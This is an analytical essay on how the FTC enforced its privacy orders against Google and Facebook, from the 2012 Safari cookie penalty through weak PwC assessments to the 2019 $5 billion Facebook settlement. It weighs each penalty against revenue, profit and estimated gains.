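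The result depends heavily on the $4 million estimate. If Google gained $10 million, the chance of being fined would have to exceed 44% to deter it, and if it gained more than $22.5 million, the fine could not have deterred it even if punishment were certain. Reback and colleagues complained that the government had not explained how it reached its figure. They argued that any estimate should cover all 190 million Safari users, since the FTC's chief technologist thought all of them had probably received a tracking cookie. An estimate of $4 million works out to about two cents per user. This may be too low for several months of targeted advertising, but there is no public figure to check it against.

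It is also unclear which gain the penalty should be compared with. If Google had not bypassed Safari's block, it would have lost the extra revenue from everyone it tracked. But it might have avoided the charge about the help page just by deleting the sentence, because, as Manatt points out, installing the cookie was arguably not deceptive in itself. So the penalty gave Google a strong reason to be careful about what it told users, and possibly a weaker one to stop tracking them.

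### Rosch's dissent and the reply

Commissioner Rosch voted against the settlement mainly because it let Google deny violating the order. He had no doubt that there was reason to believe it had done so, and he would raise the same objection in the Facebook case. In the best-known line of his dissent, he wrote that $22.5 million was "a de minimis amount of Google's profit or revenues", meaning too small to matter.

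Rosch thought the denial was harder to excuse in Google's case because this was the second time the FTC had charged the company with deception. He also rejected the possible excuse that Google needed the denial to defend itself in other lawsuits over the same conduct, because the more common wording, neither admitting nor denying liability, would have protected it adequately.

Rosch called the arrangement "unprecedented", but ChoicePoint, a data broker, had expressly denied liability in 2006 while agreeing to what was then the FTC's largest civil penalty. The FTC responded to criticism of the amount by saying that "almost any penalty can be dismissed as insufficient" for a company of Google's size. It considered $22.5 million "hardly inconsequential" given that the complaint did not allege that the conduct had brought in significant revenue or lasted very long.

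The majority was right to look at what Google earned from the violation. But the complaint was weak evidence that the gain was small, because the FTC chose what to include in it. Even without an explanation, the $4 million estimate would have been a better answer to Rosch, but the government produced it only after Consumer Watchdog challenged the settlement in court.

### Consumer Watchdog's challenge

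The settlement needed approval from a federal judge, Susan Illston. Consumer Watchdog asked her to reject it, arguing that the penalty was too small, that Google should have to admit liability and that the order did too little to stop Google from profiting further.

The last objection concerned the data Google had already collected. Deleting a cookie removes it from the user's browser but leaves the record in DoubleClick's database. Reback and colleagues argued that Google could use a person's IP address to connect the old record to a new cookie, and could study the old profiles to work out which ads would appeal to other people with similar habits. They contrasted this with Street View, where the FTC had closed its inquiry only because Google promised to delete the data and never use it.

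At the hearing, the FTC and Google answered that the data was old and had very little value. They also said that Google could not reliably link the data to individuals because it had anonymized the IP addresses. Illston accepted the FTC's judgement that the order protected consumers sufficiently. The agency had considered stricter terms but feared that they would make it harder for Google to protect users from malicious software.

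Illston approved the settlement on November 16, a few hours after the hearing (Liedtke, 2012, *Judge approves FTC's $22.5M fine of Google*). She gave her reasons in the *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2012). She had to decide whether the settlement was "fundamentally fair, adequate and reasonable", not whether it was the one she would have chosen. Because the FTC and Google had negotiated almost daily for more than two months, she had to presume the settlement valid, and anyone who objected bore a heavy burden.

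In considering the size of the penalty, Illston cited the five factors from *Reader's Digest* and noted that no one had alleged that consumers lost money or that Google earned much. Consumer Watchdog had pointed to a case in which a court awarded $37.6 million over deceptive infomercials, but she found it unpersuasive because that court had based the sum on consumers' losses. She also refused to require Google to admit liability. Courts had long approved settlements without such an admission, and insisting on one would usually prevent a compromise.

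Vladeck called the decision "a clear victory for consumers and privacy" in a statement from the FTC (2012). It was a victory for the FTC, but it shows little about whether the penalty would deter violations, because Illston did not mention the $4 million estimate in her order and the legal test did not require her to consider how likely Google was to be caught.

### Which yardsticks the penalty meets

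How large the penalty looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Google Fined $25,000 for Impeding FCC Street View Probe* (Burt, 2012) gives Google's revenue for the first quarter of 2012 as $10.65 billion. Consumer Watchdog estimated the legal maximum by assuming that only one in a thousand of the 190 million Safari users had seen the help page, and counting each as a violation worth up to $16,000.

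| Yardstick | Amount | The $22.5 million penalty as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain from the violation | up to $4 million | at least 560% |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2012 | $10.65 billion | 0.2% |
| Profit, first quarter of 2012 | $2.89 billion | 0.8% |
| Legal maximum, on Consumer Watchdog's assumption | $3.04 billion | 0.7% |

Rosch was right that the penalty was small relative to Google's profit and revenue. Google made $22.5 million in profit roughly every 17 hours, and the penalty was about 0.05% of its annualized first-quarter revenue. It was also a tiny fraction of the legal maximum, although that is normal when a violation affects so many people.

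The fine did outweigh Google's gain from the violation, which matters most for deterrence, provided that the government's estimate of that gain was about right and Google saw at least a moderate chance of getting caught. The FTC could still have justified asking for more, because a company's ability to pay is one of the five factors and Google could easily have paid ten times as much.

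## 2012 to 2018: weak checks on companies under order

The orders against Google and Facebook were supposed to make the next broken promise easier to find and more expensive. Google paid a penalty for its Safari violation less than a year after its order took effect. But the FTC brought no further case under either order until July 2019, when it charged Facebook with violations that had gone on for much of this period.

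### What the assessors checked at Google

FTC officials had expected the assessments to be rigorous. James Kohm, of the FTC's enforcement division, said in 2011 that the agency did not want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp their procedures". David Vladeck said in 2012 that auditors would make sure the companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy".

Gray, a lawyer and fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, compared these statements with the published versions of the assessments. Google's covered just seven points:

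1. Google has a written privacy programme.
2. Specific employees work on it.
3. Google has a process for assessing privacy risks.
4. It has procedures for dealing with the risks it identifies.
5. It monitors whether the programme is effective.
6. It has contracts with outside companies that are capable of protecting privacy.
7. It adjusts the programme when its business changes.

The assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), looked for some evidence of each of the seven points. It confirmed, for example, that Google had a public privacy policy, trained some of its employees and had a form for managers to fill in when a privacy issue came up. Gray called the points "so vague or duplicative as to be meaningless".

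A company could meet all seven and still break a specific promise, as Google did. Its first assessment covered the period of the Safari violation, but the published version does not mention the violation. PwC concluded that Google "has implemented and maintains a comprehensive Privacy Program", according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). The assessors also do not seem to have collected, let alone checked, the privacy statements Google made outside its official policy, such as the promise to Safari users, which was on a help page.

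### How attestation differs from testing

Google and Facebook both chose a type of review called an attestation. The company's managers write statements about their own privacy controls, known as management assertions. An accountant then gives an opinion on whether the controls work as described. PwC's opinion on Google was "based upon" the privacy programme set out in the managers' assertion.

This can become circular, because the company chooses what it will be judged on. Gray quotes a security specialist who compared a similar kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar and sets its height, and the certifier confirms only that the athlete cleared it.

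Another specialist she quotes uses passwords to explain what testing would add. An assessor checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a tester tries to set up an account with a weak one. Testing a privacy promise in the same way would mean tracing users' data through the company's systems. Privacy audits usually rely on a map of these data flows, but the published assessments show no sign of one.

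In the assessments, PwC wrote that it had "independently tested each Google privacy control" through inquiry, observation and inspection. In accounting, however, an "inquiry" can be as simple as asking an employee whether the managers' claims are true.

Attestation seems especially unsuited to privacy. Most of the FTC's privacy cases arose from something a company had overlooked or not properly explained to its users. Managers are unlikely to write assertions about a problem they haven't noticed, and they have even less reason to mention one they want to hide.

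Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, so the hidden parts might describe more demanding tests. But a congressional staff member who worked on oversight of Facebook gave MLex a similar account, and Congress can obtain the full versions. The staff member said the assessments measured whether new employees attended privacy training, not whether they followed the rules afterwards.

Hoofnagle (2016) had already criticized the system in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments*, after studying reports on Google and on TRENDnet, a maker of internet-connected cameras. In accounting, "assessment" is a technical term for a review that is less intense than an audit. He argued that many people in policy circles did not know this, which allowed the FTC and the companies to present the assessments as more rigorous than they were. The public version of Google's 2012 assessment was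 22 pages long, and he asked how such a short document could cover everything the company did with data across its many products.

He also argued that regulators relied so heavily on assessments because consumer protection agencies generally lacked both the legal authority and the political will to impose large enough fines. In his view, only a fine of at least nine figures would change how a dominant platform behaved. That threshold is debatable, because Google's $22.5 million penalty was several times the government's estimate of its gain. But weak monitoring strengthens his case for large fines, because companies that are less likely to be caught need a larger penalty to deter them.

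An FTC spokesman said in 2018 that the commission believed its privacy audits worked, and a 2015 review by the agency's inspector general had found no problems with how it oversaw the orders. Vladeck was less confident by 2019. "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently," he told MLex.

The FTC could have demanded more even under the existing orders. It could ask Google or Facebook for documents, which they had to provide within ten days, or insist on a better assessment. In 2017 it penalized one company, the rewards service Upromise, partly for submitting assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope", and the new order let the agency approve or reject the scope and design of future assessments.

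Accepting a weak assessment could also make a later case harder to bring. When the FTC pursued the identity-protection company LifeLock in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security when an outside assessor had approved it.

### PwC's three reports on Facebook

Facebook also hired PwC, which put thirteen people on the first assessment, according to Facebook's (2013) cover letter. Facebook (2015) later wrote to the FTC that its privacy programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC assessed the programme in 2013, 2015 and 2017, and each time found the privacy controls to be "operating with sufficient effectiveness".

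Facebook gave some makers of phones and other devices special access to its users' profile information, after a certification process in which the manufacturers gave assurances about how they would behave. In its first report, PwC found little evidence that Facebook checked these assurances, and warned that the "lack of comprehensive monitoring" made it harder to detect privacy settings that manufacturers had implemented wrongly.

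Facebook responded by changing the control to require only that manufacturers agree to its data use policy. PwC found no exceptions when it tested the new version in the next two assessments. Facebook described the change in a 2018 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, which MLex reported. PwC had found a real weakness, but it disappeared from later reports because Facebook lowered the standard. Whether the manufacturers' access broke the order is a separate question. Facebook argued that they counted as "service providers", which the order allowed.

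In June 2015 the FTC asked how PwC's latest assessment of Facebook had dealt with companies Facebook had bought, because the report did not show this. PwC answered that affiliates that operated independently were outside the assessment's scope, except where they used Facebook's own privacy controls. The FTC asked again in 2017, and Facebook replied that it had since added a control for acquisitions and that PwC had tested the company's process for assessing them.

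The letters, which EPIC obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, suggest that FTC staff did read the assessments, although EPIC had accused the agency of failing to review them. But the staff's questions were about which businesses PwC had covered, and the answers would not have shown whether a control on Facebook's main service stopped anyone from taking data.

The 2017 assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, in late 2015, Facebook discovered that the developer of a personality quiz app had sold information on millions of Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). Later estimates put the number affected at 87 million. PwC still gave Facebook a clean report, which EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, called "extraordinary".

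PwC may not have known about the incident. 9to5Mac reported that it was unclear whether Facebook had told the firm or was required to. The app also collected its data in 2014, when Facebook still allowed this, so the collection mostly falls in the period covered by the 2015 assessment. Neither point is much of a defense of the system, because an outside assessor that learns of a major incident only if the company volunteers it can't add much to what the company chooses to tell the FTC.

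A tougher audit might not have been enough. Ireland's data protection regulator audited Facebook in 2011 and found that the company's safeguards for outside apps did not keep users' data secure. The regulator required 45 detailed changes, according to Gray. EPIC reports that when the regulator returned in 2012, it judged Facebook's response on apps "satisfactory". The quiz app took users' data two years later. Outside reviews can still produce serious criticism under the right conditions. A later assessor of Facebook reported "substantial" shortfalls, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

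The government has only five years to bring a civil penalty case, so a violation that stays hidden long enough may go unpunished. According to Gray, it is unsettled whether the five years start when the company breaks the order or when the FTC finds out.

### WhatsApp's promises after its sale to Facebook

A company could also make a promise when it needed one and change it a few years later, a problem that better assessments would not have solved.

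In early 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp, which had promised users that it collected and shared little data. Both companies said that WhatsApp's privacy practices would stay the same after the sale. That April, Jessica Rich, Vladeck's successor at the FTC's consumer protection bureau, reminded them in a letter quoted by the law firm Hunton that WhatsApp's promises "exceed the protections currently promised to Facebook users".

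Rich warned that breaking these promises could violate Section 5 and possibly Facebook's order. According to the FTC, she told the companies in the letter to get users' affirmative consent before materially changing how they used data WhatsApp had already collected. For data collected later, she recommended only that they let users opt out of changes.

In August 2016 WhatsApp updated its terms to allow linking users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. WhatsApp already had these numbers because people sign up with them, so this looks like the kind of change Rich had in mind. An FTC case would probably have depended on how clearly WhatsApp asked for consent. EPIC and another campaign group, the Center for Digital Democracy, complained to the FTC that year, but by late 2019 the agency had taken no further action. The FTC therefore never decided whether WhatsApp had broken its promise.

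In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million under EU merger law for giving incorrect or misleading information about its purchase of WhatsApp, according to the Commission's *Mergers* (2017). When Facebook sought approval for the purchase in 2014, it told the Commission twice that it would be unable to match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts reliably by automated means. The Commission concluded that this was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. It called Facebook's conduct "at least negligent" and said the decision was unrelated to privacy or consumer protection. Facebook admitted fault and did not plan to appeal, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EU Commission fines Facebook €110m for providing misleading information* (2017).

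The legal maximum was 1% of Facebook's annual turnover, about twice the fine, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*. Facebook therefore paid roughly two days' revenue. The Commission reduced the fine because the company had cooperated.

It is hard to say what Facebook gained by misleading the Commission. In 2014 officials had also considered what would happen if account matching were possible, and concluded that the merger would still not harm competition. The Commission therefore decided that the false statement had made no difference to the outcome and left the approval in place, which the European consumer organisation BEUC regretted. Still, Facebook could not have been sure in 2014 that an honest answer would not hurt its case, and a company in that position might well risk a fine of this size to avoid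 a longer review of a major purchase.

### Google and the DoubleClick data

Google had bought DoubleClick, the advertising network from the Safari case, almost ten years before it changed its promise. People were already concerned about what DoubleClick might do with its records of their browsing. In 1999 DoubleClick bought a data broker that held people's names, addresses and offline interests, which would have let it put names to those records. It sold the broker at a loss after an FTC investigation.

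When Google announced its purchase of DoubleClick in 2007, the privacy policy said that DoubleClick would target ads based only on "non-personally-identifiable information". Google's chief legal adviser gave a Senate subcommittee a similar assurance, according to AdExchanger's *Big Tech Beware Congress Is Learning Ad Tech Lingo*. In 2012 Google started combining user data from its own services, such as Gmail and search, but kept the DoubleClick records separate.

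On June 28, 2016, Google crossed out the sentence in its privacy policy that had promised to keep DoubleClick's browsing records separate from personal information held by its other services. The new text said that Google "may" combine them. ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking* explained that Google could now in principle build a profile of a named person from their emails, searches and visits to other websites. DoubleClick's tracking was then on half of the million most popular sites.

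Google asked existing users to opt in through a notice with titles such as "Some new features for your Google account", and turned the setting on by default for new accounts. The company told ProPublica that the change was "100% optional" and would not affect users who did not opt in. The notice attracted little attention at first, and some press coverage described it as giving people more control over ads.

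In December 2016 two advocacy groups, Consumer Watchdog and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, filed a complaint with the FTC alleging that Google had violated both Section 5 and its earlier agreements with the agency. They also alleged that users "had no way to discern from the wording" that Google was abandoning a practice of nearly ten years (quoted in Mintz's *#MLWashingtonCyberWatch*, 2017). The FTC has never announced a case over the change, so here too nobody established that Google had broken the law.

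The legal case against Google looks weaker than the one against WhatsApp. According to Daily Research News Online's *Watchdogs Slam Google's 'Deceptive' Privacy Change* (2016), Google had promised in 2007 not to combine the data without users' opt-in consent. It did ask existing users for consent, and people who opened accounts later had never received the old promise. The best argument against Google is that the notice did not make clear what people were agreeing to. It described the end of a privacy protection as "some new features," and under its deception policy the FTC considers the overall impression a notice gives.

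Four years later, at a 2020 hearing, Representative Val Demings accused Google of a "bait-and-switch", according to MediaPost's *Lawmaker Accuses Google Of Privacy 'Bait-And-Switch'*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed that he had approved the decision.

According to Consumer Watchdog, the groups also claimed in their complaint that Google's assurances had led regulators to approve the purchase. If so, Google had already received the main benefit of its promise before changing it. Asking users for consent in 2016 might protect them, but it could not let regulators reconsider their approval.

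### Why EPIC could not force the FTC to act

If the FTC did not act on a complaint, the people who filed it could not take the matter to court. EPIC established this in 2012, when it tried to stop Google from combining data across more than 60 of its services.

Google announced the plan that January, to take effect on March 1. EPIC believed the plan would violate the Buzz order in several ways, including by sharing personal information without consent. Because EPIC had not signed the order, it could not enforce the order against Google directly, so it sued the FTC, asking the court to make the agency enforce it. The FTC called the lawsuit "completely baseless".

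On February 24, 2012, Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission*. She relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court case in which prisoners tried to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs used in executions. The Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law unless Congress has given them a standard for judging it. The Court reasoned that an agency has to consider whether it would win and whether its staff would be better used elsewhere, and that it knows more about both than a judge does.

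EPIC's best argument came from the FTC Act, under which anyone who violates an order "shall forfeit and pay" a civil penalty. EPIC read "shall" as a command. Jackson agreed, but found that the command applied to the company that had broken the order and did not require the FTC to do anything. EPIC also argued that it was only asking the agency to enforce an existing order, not to start a new case, but Jackson found that this made no legal difference.

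Jackson stressed that she had not considered whether Google's plan would break the order, and said EPIC had raised "serious concerns that may well be legitimate". The appeals court upheld her ruling on March 5, four days after Google had made the change. The FTC had told Jackson that it was reviewing the plan, but it did not bring a charge over it. Dutch regulators found in 2014 that the new policy violated Dutch privacy law, and threatened Google with $19 million in fines unless it fixed the problem, according to EPIC.

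A good argument for the rule is that if any group could make the FTC bring a case, courts and campaigners would end up setting the priorities of an agency with a few dozen privacy staff. But the rule also means that a user who finds a clear violation of an order can only complain and wait. EPIC learned from records requests that by 2019 the FTC had more than 26,000 pending complaints about Facebook. Many of these may have had nothing to do with the order, so the number is better evidence of how hard it was to get the agency's attention than of how often Facebook broke its promises.

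The FTC moved faster after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. On March 20, 2018, EPIC and other groups urged it to investigate Facebook, and six days later the agency confirmed it was investigating, according to EPIC.

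## 2018 to 2020: Facebook's 5 billion dollar penalty

The scandal that prompted the FTC's investigation began in 2014, when Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, paid Facebook users a few dollars each to take a personality quiz through an app. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook gave it their profile information and that of their friends, who had not agreed to this. Each person who installed it exposed the data of around 320 others on average, bringing the total to as many as 87 million people.

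Kogan could compare people's quiz answers with the Facebook pages they had "liked", work out which likes tended to go with which personality traits, and estimate the personalities of their friends who had never taken the quiz. Research cited in the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) suggests that such estimates can be more accurate than estimates made by a person's friends and family. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, whose clients wanted to aim messages at American voters.

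Facebook's rules allowed Kogan to collect the data but not to sell it. Facebook knew about the sale by December 2015, removed the app, and asked Kogan and the firm to delete the data. In March 2018 the New York Times and the Observer reported that the firm had kept at least some of it.

The sale broke the rules, but Kogan had obtained the data in the same way as many other app developers. When the government sued Facebook on July 24, 2019, the case was mostly about what the company had told users while it gave their information to app developers. None of the six charges depended on what Cambridge Analytica had done. The FTC brought separate cases against Kogan and the firm's former chief executive.

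### The charges against Facebook

Around the time Facebook accepted the 2012 order, it put a warning at the top of its privacy settings page that the people you share with "can always share your information with others, including apps". Four months after the order took effect, Facebook removed the warning from its website, and in March 2013 it did the same on phones. Users could still choose to show a post only to "Friends", but Facebook continued to make those posts available to the apps their friends used.

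To prevent this, users had to find a setting called "Apps others use" at the bottom of a separate page. Nothing on the tab leading to that page indicated that it covered apps users had not installed themselves. Very few people changed the setting. The FTC had accused Facebook of essentially the same deception in the first count of its earlier complaint.

Facebook's staff knew that apps were taking a lot of data. In September 2013 they reviewed a set of apps and found one that had made more than 450 million requests for data in 30 days, about 33 times its number of monthly users. "We are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason," one employee wrote. By then Facebook had decided to end apps' access to friends' data, but most developers kept that access until April 2015.

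Facebook announced the change at its developer conference in April 2014, telling the audience that from then on "everyone has to choose to share their own data". It did not tell users that existing apps could go on collecting their friends' data for another year. When that year ended, Facebook privately let more than two dozen developers continue, including makers of games and dating apps. Facebook had given a few of them access as part of a test and left it on until June 2018.

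Some of this may have been carelessness. According to the Daily Herald, Facebook said on the day of the settlement that Microsoft and Sony still had access to friends' data, and called this its own mistake. It said the cause was old code that supported features such as using Facebook on older PlayStation consoles. Carelessness is no defense to a charge of deception, but it matters for deterrence, because a company that doesn't know it is breaking a promise can't weigh the gain against the fine.

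The evidence about advertising is harder to explain as an accident. In internal documents from 2013, Facebook staff set out how they would decide which apps should lose access to data. They would ask a developer that had spent more than $250,000 on mobile advertising with Facebook to confirm that it needed the data, and would cut off any developer that had spent less.

Facebook did little to check developers before giving them data, beyond making them tick a box to accept its policies, so it relied on punishing violations afterwards. The government alleged that the severity and speed of the punishment varied with how much the developer was worth to Facebook, and charged this as a failure to maintain the reasonable privacy programme that the 2012 order required. Facebook did not tell its outside assessor, PwC, about the practice. Its records were so poor that in 2018 it could not work out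 where most of the data had gone.

One of the two remaining charges concerned face recognition. In April 2018 Facebook told users that it would recognize their faces in photos "if you have it turned on". But about 60 million users still had an older version of the setting, which was on unless they had switched it off.

Facebook had also encouraged people to protect their accounts by adding a phone number, to which it would text a login code. It then used those numbers to target ads at them without adequately disclosing this. The government charged this as a new deception under Section 5, not as a violation of the 2012 order, so this count alone could not lead to a civil penalty.

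### What Facebook agreed to

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The money went into the government's general fund, as Linebaugh explains, so the users whose data Facebook had shared received none of it. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, the wording Commissioner Rosch had wanted in 2012.

The company also accepted a new twenty-year order, attached to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). Several of its terms directly addressed the charges. Facebook had to punish developers based on how serious their violations were, regardless of their value to the company. It could no longer target ads using phone numbers it had already collected for security. It had to delete the affected users' face recognition data unless they gave express consent.

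Most of the new duties, however, concerned how Facebook was run. It had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, who would meet at least four times a year and talk to the outside assessor without managers present. Shareholders could remove a member for good-faith work on the committee only by a two-thirds vote. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controlled nearly 60% of the votes, so he could not do this alone.

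Zuckerberg personally had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied with the order, and every year that the company complied with the whole order. A false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. But the order let him rely solely on his own knowledge, certifications from his staff and certain written reports and summaries. He would probably avoid those penalties if he signed in good faith because his staff had misinformed him, so the certifications would be more useful if he knew about a problem and signed anyway.

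The order also corrected the main weakness of PwC's assessments by barring the assessor from relying primarily on what Facebook's managers asserted. The assessor had to list the evidence it examined and explain why that evidence was sufficient. The FTC could approve or reject the assessor, and Facebook had to disclose all material facts to it. If an outside developer misused the data of 500 or more users, Facebook had to report the misuse to the FTC within 30 days of confirming it.

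Facebook had to describe in writing any material privacy risk that a new product posed, along with any safeguards it had considered and rejected. These records could make it harder for the company to claim in a later case that nobody had foreseen a problem.

### The release

In return, the government released Facebook, its officers and its directors from all claims that they had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, including violations the FTC did not know about. The government also gave up every consumer protection claim under Section 5 that the FTC knew of by that date.

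The three commissioners in the majority, Joe Simons, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, defended the release as an ordinary bargaining chip. They stressed that the FTC could still bring a Section 5 case over older conduct it had not known about. This is true, but a first violation of Section 5 carries no civil penalty, so if Facebook had secretly broken the order in some other way, the FTC could still sue over the deception but could no longer fine the company for it.

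Chopra wrote that he could not find any other FTC order with a release as broad. He thought the release rewarded Facebook for keeping quiet about violations. He also objected that the government had not listed the "known" claims it was giving up. These might include claims under the children's privacy law, since violating that law also counts as violating the FTC Act. EPIC (2019) raised a similar concern about the thousands of complaints against Facebook pending at the FTC, and filed an urgent request to see them.

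The government later told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), which had to approve the settlement, that the FTC knew of no violations beyond those in the complaint. It added that the vast majority of complaints about Facebook did not raise a privacy issue. This answers much of the objection about known claims, but not the one about unknown violations of the order. Chopra had suggested requiring Facebook to attest that it knew of no other violations. That seems a modest requirement for a company receiving such a broad release, and the majority did not explain why the settlement lacked it.

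### Zuckerberg's role

The release also protected Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer. Chopra pointed out that the majority cited no depositions of either of them, or of any other officer or director. He wrote that Facebook had resisted handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files. He also cited a press report that, for a time, staff could not ban an app without Zuckerberg's personal approval.

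An FTC order binds a company's officers as well as the company, and the officers must take reasonable steps to ensure that the company complies. Chopra believed there was already enough evidence to charge Zuckerberg. He contrasted the release with the FTC's treatment of small companies, whose executives it routinely investigated and charged, including over privacy. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, also wanted the FTC to name Zuckerberg in the complaint and the order.

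Simons and colleagues replied that this put "optics over substance". The order already reduced Zuckerberg's power over privacy decisions, and they saw no public interest in keeping the right to sue him for violations they had not found. Their staff had reviewed millions of pages of documents over more than a year. But the majority did not say that anyone had questioned Zuckerberg under oath, and if nobody did, the failure to find evidence against him is less reassuring.

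### What a court would have ordered

The commissioners approved the settlement three to two, with the Republicans in favor and the Democrats against (Common Dreams, 2019). They disagreed mainly about how to judge it. The majority asked whether the FTC could have won more at trial, while Chopra asked whether the settlement would stop Facebook from doing the same thing again.

Past penalties supported the FTC majority's decision to settle. The largest civil penalty a court had awarded in a litigated FTC consumer protection case was $168 million against Dish Network, or 12% of its profits. Facebook's penalty was about 30 times as large and came to 23% of its 2018 profit. The previous record penalties in privacy cases were also far smaller. Equifax, a credit reporting company, had agreed to pay $275 million and Uber $148 million, according to the FTC.

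The Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019) explains how the FTC calculated the range of penalties it sought. The FTC counted a violation each time someone viewed a Facebook page containing an allegedly deceptive statement, which gave about 900 million violations. The $5 billion penalty therefore came to about $5.56 per violation, compared with $2.54 for Dish and ten cents for Reader's Digest.

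Going to trial would have been risky for the FTC. If it had an 80% chance of winning, the average award after a win would have had to exceed $6.25 billion, about 37 times the Dish record, to beat the settlement on money alone. A trial would also have taken years, and Facebook would have kept its existing practices in the meantime unless a court stopped it sooner.

Facebook made the same argument to the court, claiming that the penalty was "orders of magnitude greater" than the FTC could reasonably have won. But a company that expected to lose $500 million at trial would not normally agree to pay $5 billion unless it was getting something else valuable in return. Facebook may have feared a much larger award than it admitted, or it may have highly valued the release, keeping Zuckerberg out of the case and avoiding years of disclosures. Either explanation gives some support to Chopra, who doubted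 that the FTC had got the better of the bargain.

### What the order left alone

Chopra and Slaughter complained that Facebook could go on collecting and using as much data as before. Chopra thought the violations came from the company's business model, since Facebook makes more money from advertising when it knows more about its users. The order made Facebook document privacy risks but let the company decide which risks were acceptable. Chopra compared this to ordering carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seat belts and then decide whether to install them.

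He had similar doubts about the privacy committee. It could not veto management's decisions, and its members owed their legal duty to shareholders, not users. A separate nominating committee would choose the members, but Zuckerberg's votes gave him great influence over who sat on that committee. Slaughter wanted specific limits on when Facebook could collect and share data. She would have preferred to take the company and Zuckerberg to court, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine we should have taken Facebook to court*.

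Simons and colleagues answered that a court could order only remedies connected to the violations the FTC had proved, and was unlikely to reorganize Facebook's board because the FTC had not alleged that the board's structure was illegal. They considered limits on how much data companies could collect a matter for Congress.

The majority had said the FTC could get only what it could win in litigation or negotiate. Chopra's best reply was that the FTC could impose new restrictions without a trial. Under its own rules, it could order Facebook to explain why the 2012 order should not be rewritten, hold a hearing and then change the order. Facebook could appeal, but Chopra expected judges to give the FTC's decision considerable deference. The majority did not discuss this option in its statement. It might have failed on appeal, especially if the new limits went well beyond the violations, but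 it was a real alternative, and the FTC could have sought a civil penalty in court at the same time.

### Was the penalty larger than the gain?

Chopra also objected that the majority had not estimated what Facebook gained from the violations. In Google's Safari case, the government could argue that the penalty was more than five times the gain. The majority in the Facebook case compared the penalty with revenue, profit and earlier penalties, none of which shows whether Facebook's gain exceeded the penalty.

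Chopra believed that a proper estimate would be well above $5 billion. Facebook went public in 2012 and soon had to show investors that it could make money on phones. Friends' data helped attract app developers. Popular apps kept people on Facebook, where they saw more ads, and some developers gave Facebook their own data in return for access. Chopra argued that many users would have opted out if they had known how, which would have left Facebook with less to offer developers. He cited studies suggesting that as many as 75% of users were interested in tighter privacy settings.

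This is a plausible account of how Facebook gained, but not an estimate of how much. People who want more privacy in general might not have bothered to change this setting. Facebook's revenue also tripled between 2015, when it cut off most apps, and 2018, so its later growth did not depend on giving friends' data to every developer. But sharing the data may already have brought most of its benefit by then, by helping Facebook become a platform that developers and advertisers had to use.

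Facebook's revenue from 2013 to 2018, roughly the period of the violations, was about $162 billion. If the violations produced more than about 3% of that, they brought in more than the $5 billion penalty, before subtracting the cost of earning it. If Facebook had seen only a 50% chance of having to pay, about 1.5% of revenue would have been enough to match the expected penalty.

| Yardstick | Amount | The $5 billion penalty as a share of it |
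|---|---|---|
| Gain from the violations | unknown | unknown |
| Revenue, 2018 | $55.8 billion | 9% |
| Profit, 2018 | about $22 billion | 23% |
| Revenue, 2013 to 2018 | about $162 billion | 3% |
| Legal maximum, at one violation per page view | about $38 trillion | 0.01% |

Either side could therefore be right about the gain. But the FTC could demand the relevant documents and had investigated for over a year, so it was much better placed than anyone else outside Facebook to estimate it. The public would have learned more from a rough range than from the comparison with Dish.

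### What the share price can show

On July 12, 2019, twelve days before the official announcement, the press reported that the FTC had approved a settlement of about $5 billion. Facebook's shares closed about 1.8% higher that day, adding roughly $10 billion to the company's market value, about twice the fine.

Critics took the rise in Facebook's share price as a sign that the settlement was weak. Eric Null of the think tank New America complained that Facebook "was rewarded on the stock market", in a statement collected in the Benton Institute's *Reactions to FTC's $5 Billion Settlement with Facebook for Privacy Violations*.

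But share prices respond to how news differs from what investors already expected. In April, Facebook had told investors that it expected to lose between $3 billion and $5 billion over the FTC's inquiry, and had set aside $3 billion. The share price probably already reflected most of the fine. Investors may also have feared something worse, such as limits on targeted advertising.

To see how this works, suppose investors had thought there was a 60% chance of a $5 billion fine and a 40% chance of restrictions that would cost Facebook $30 billion. The expected cost would be

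0.6 × $5 billion + 0.4 × $30 billion = $15 billion

If they then learned that Facebook would only pay the fine, the expected cost would fall to $5 billion and the company's value would rise by $10 billion, even though the fine would still have cost Facebook $5 billion.

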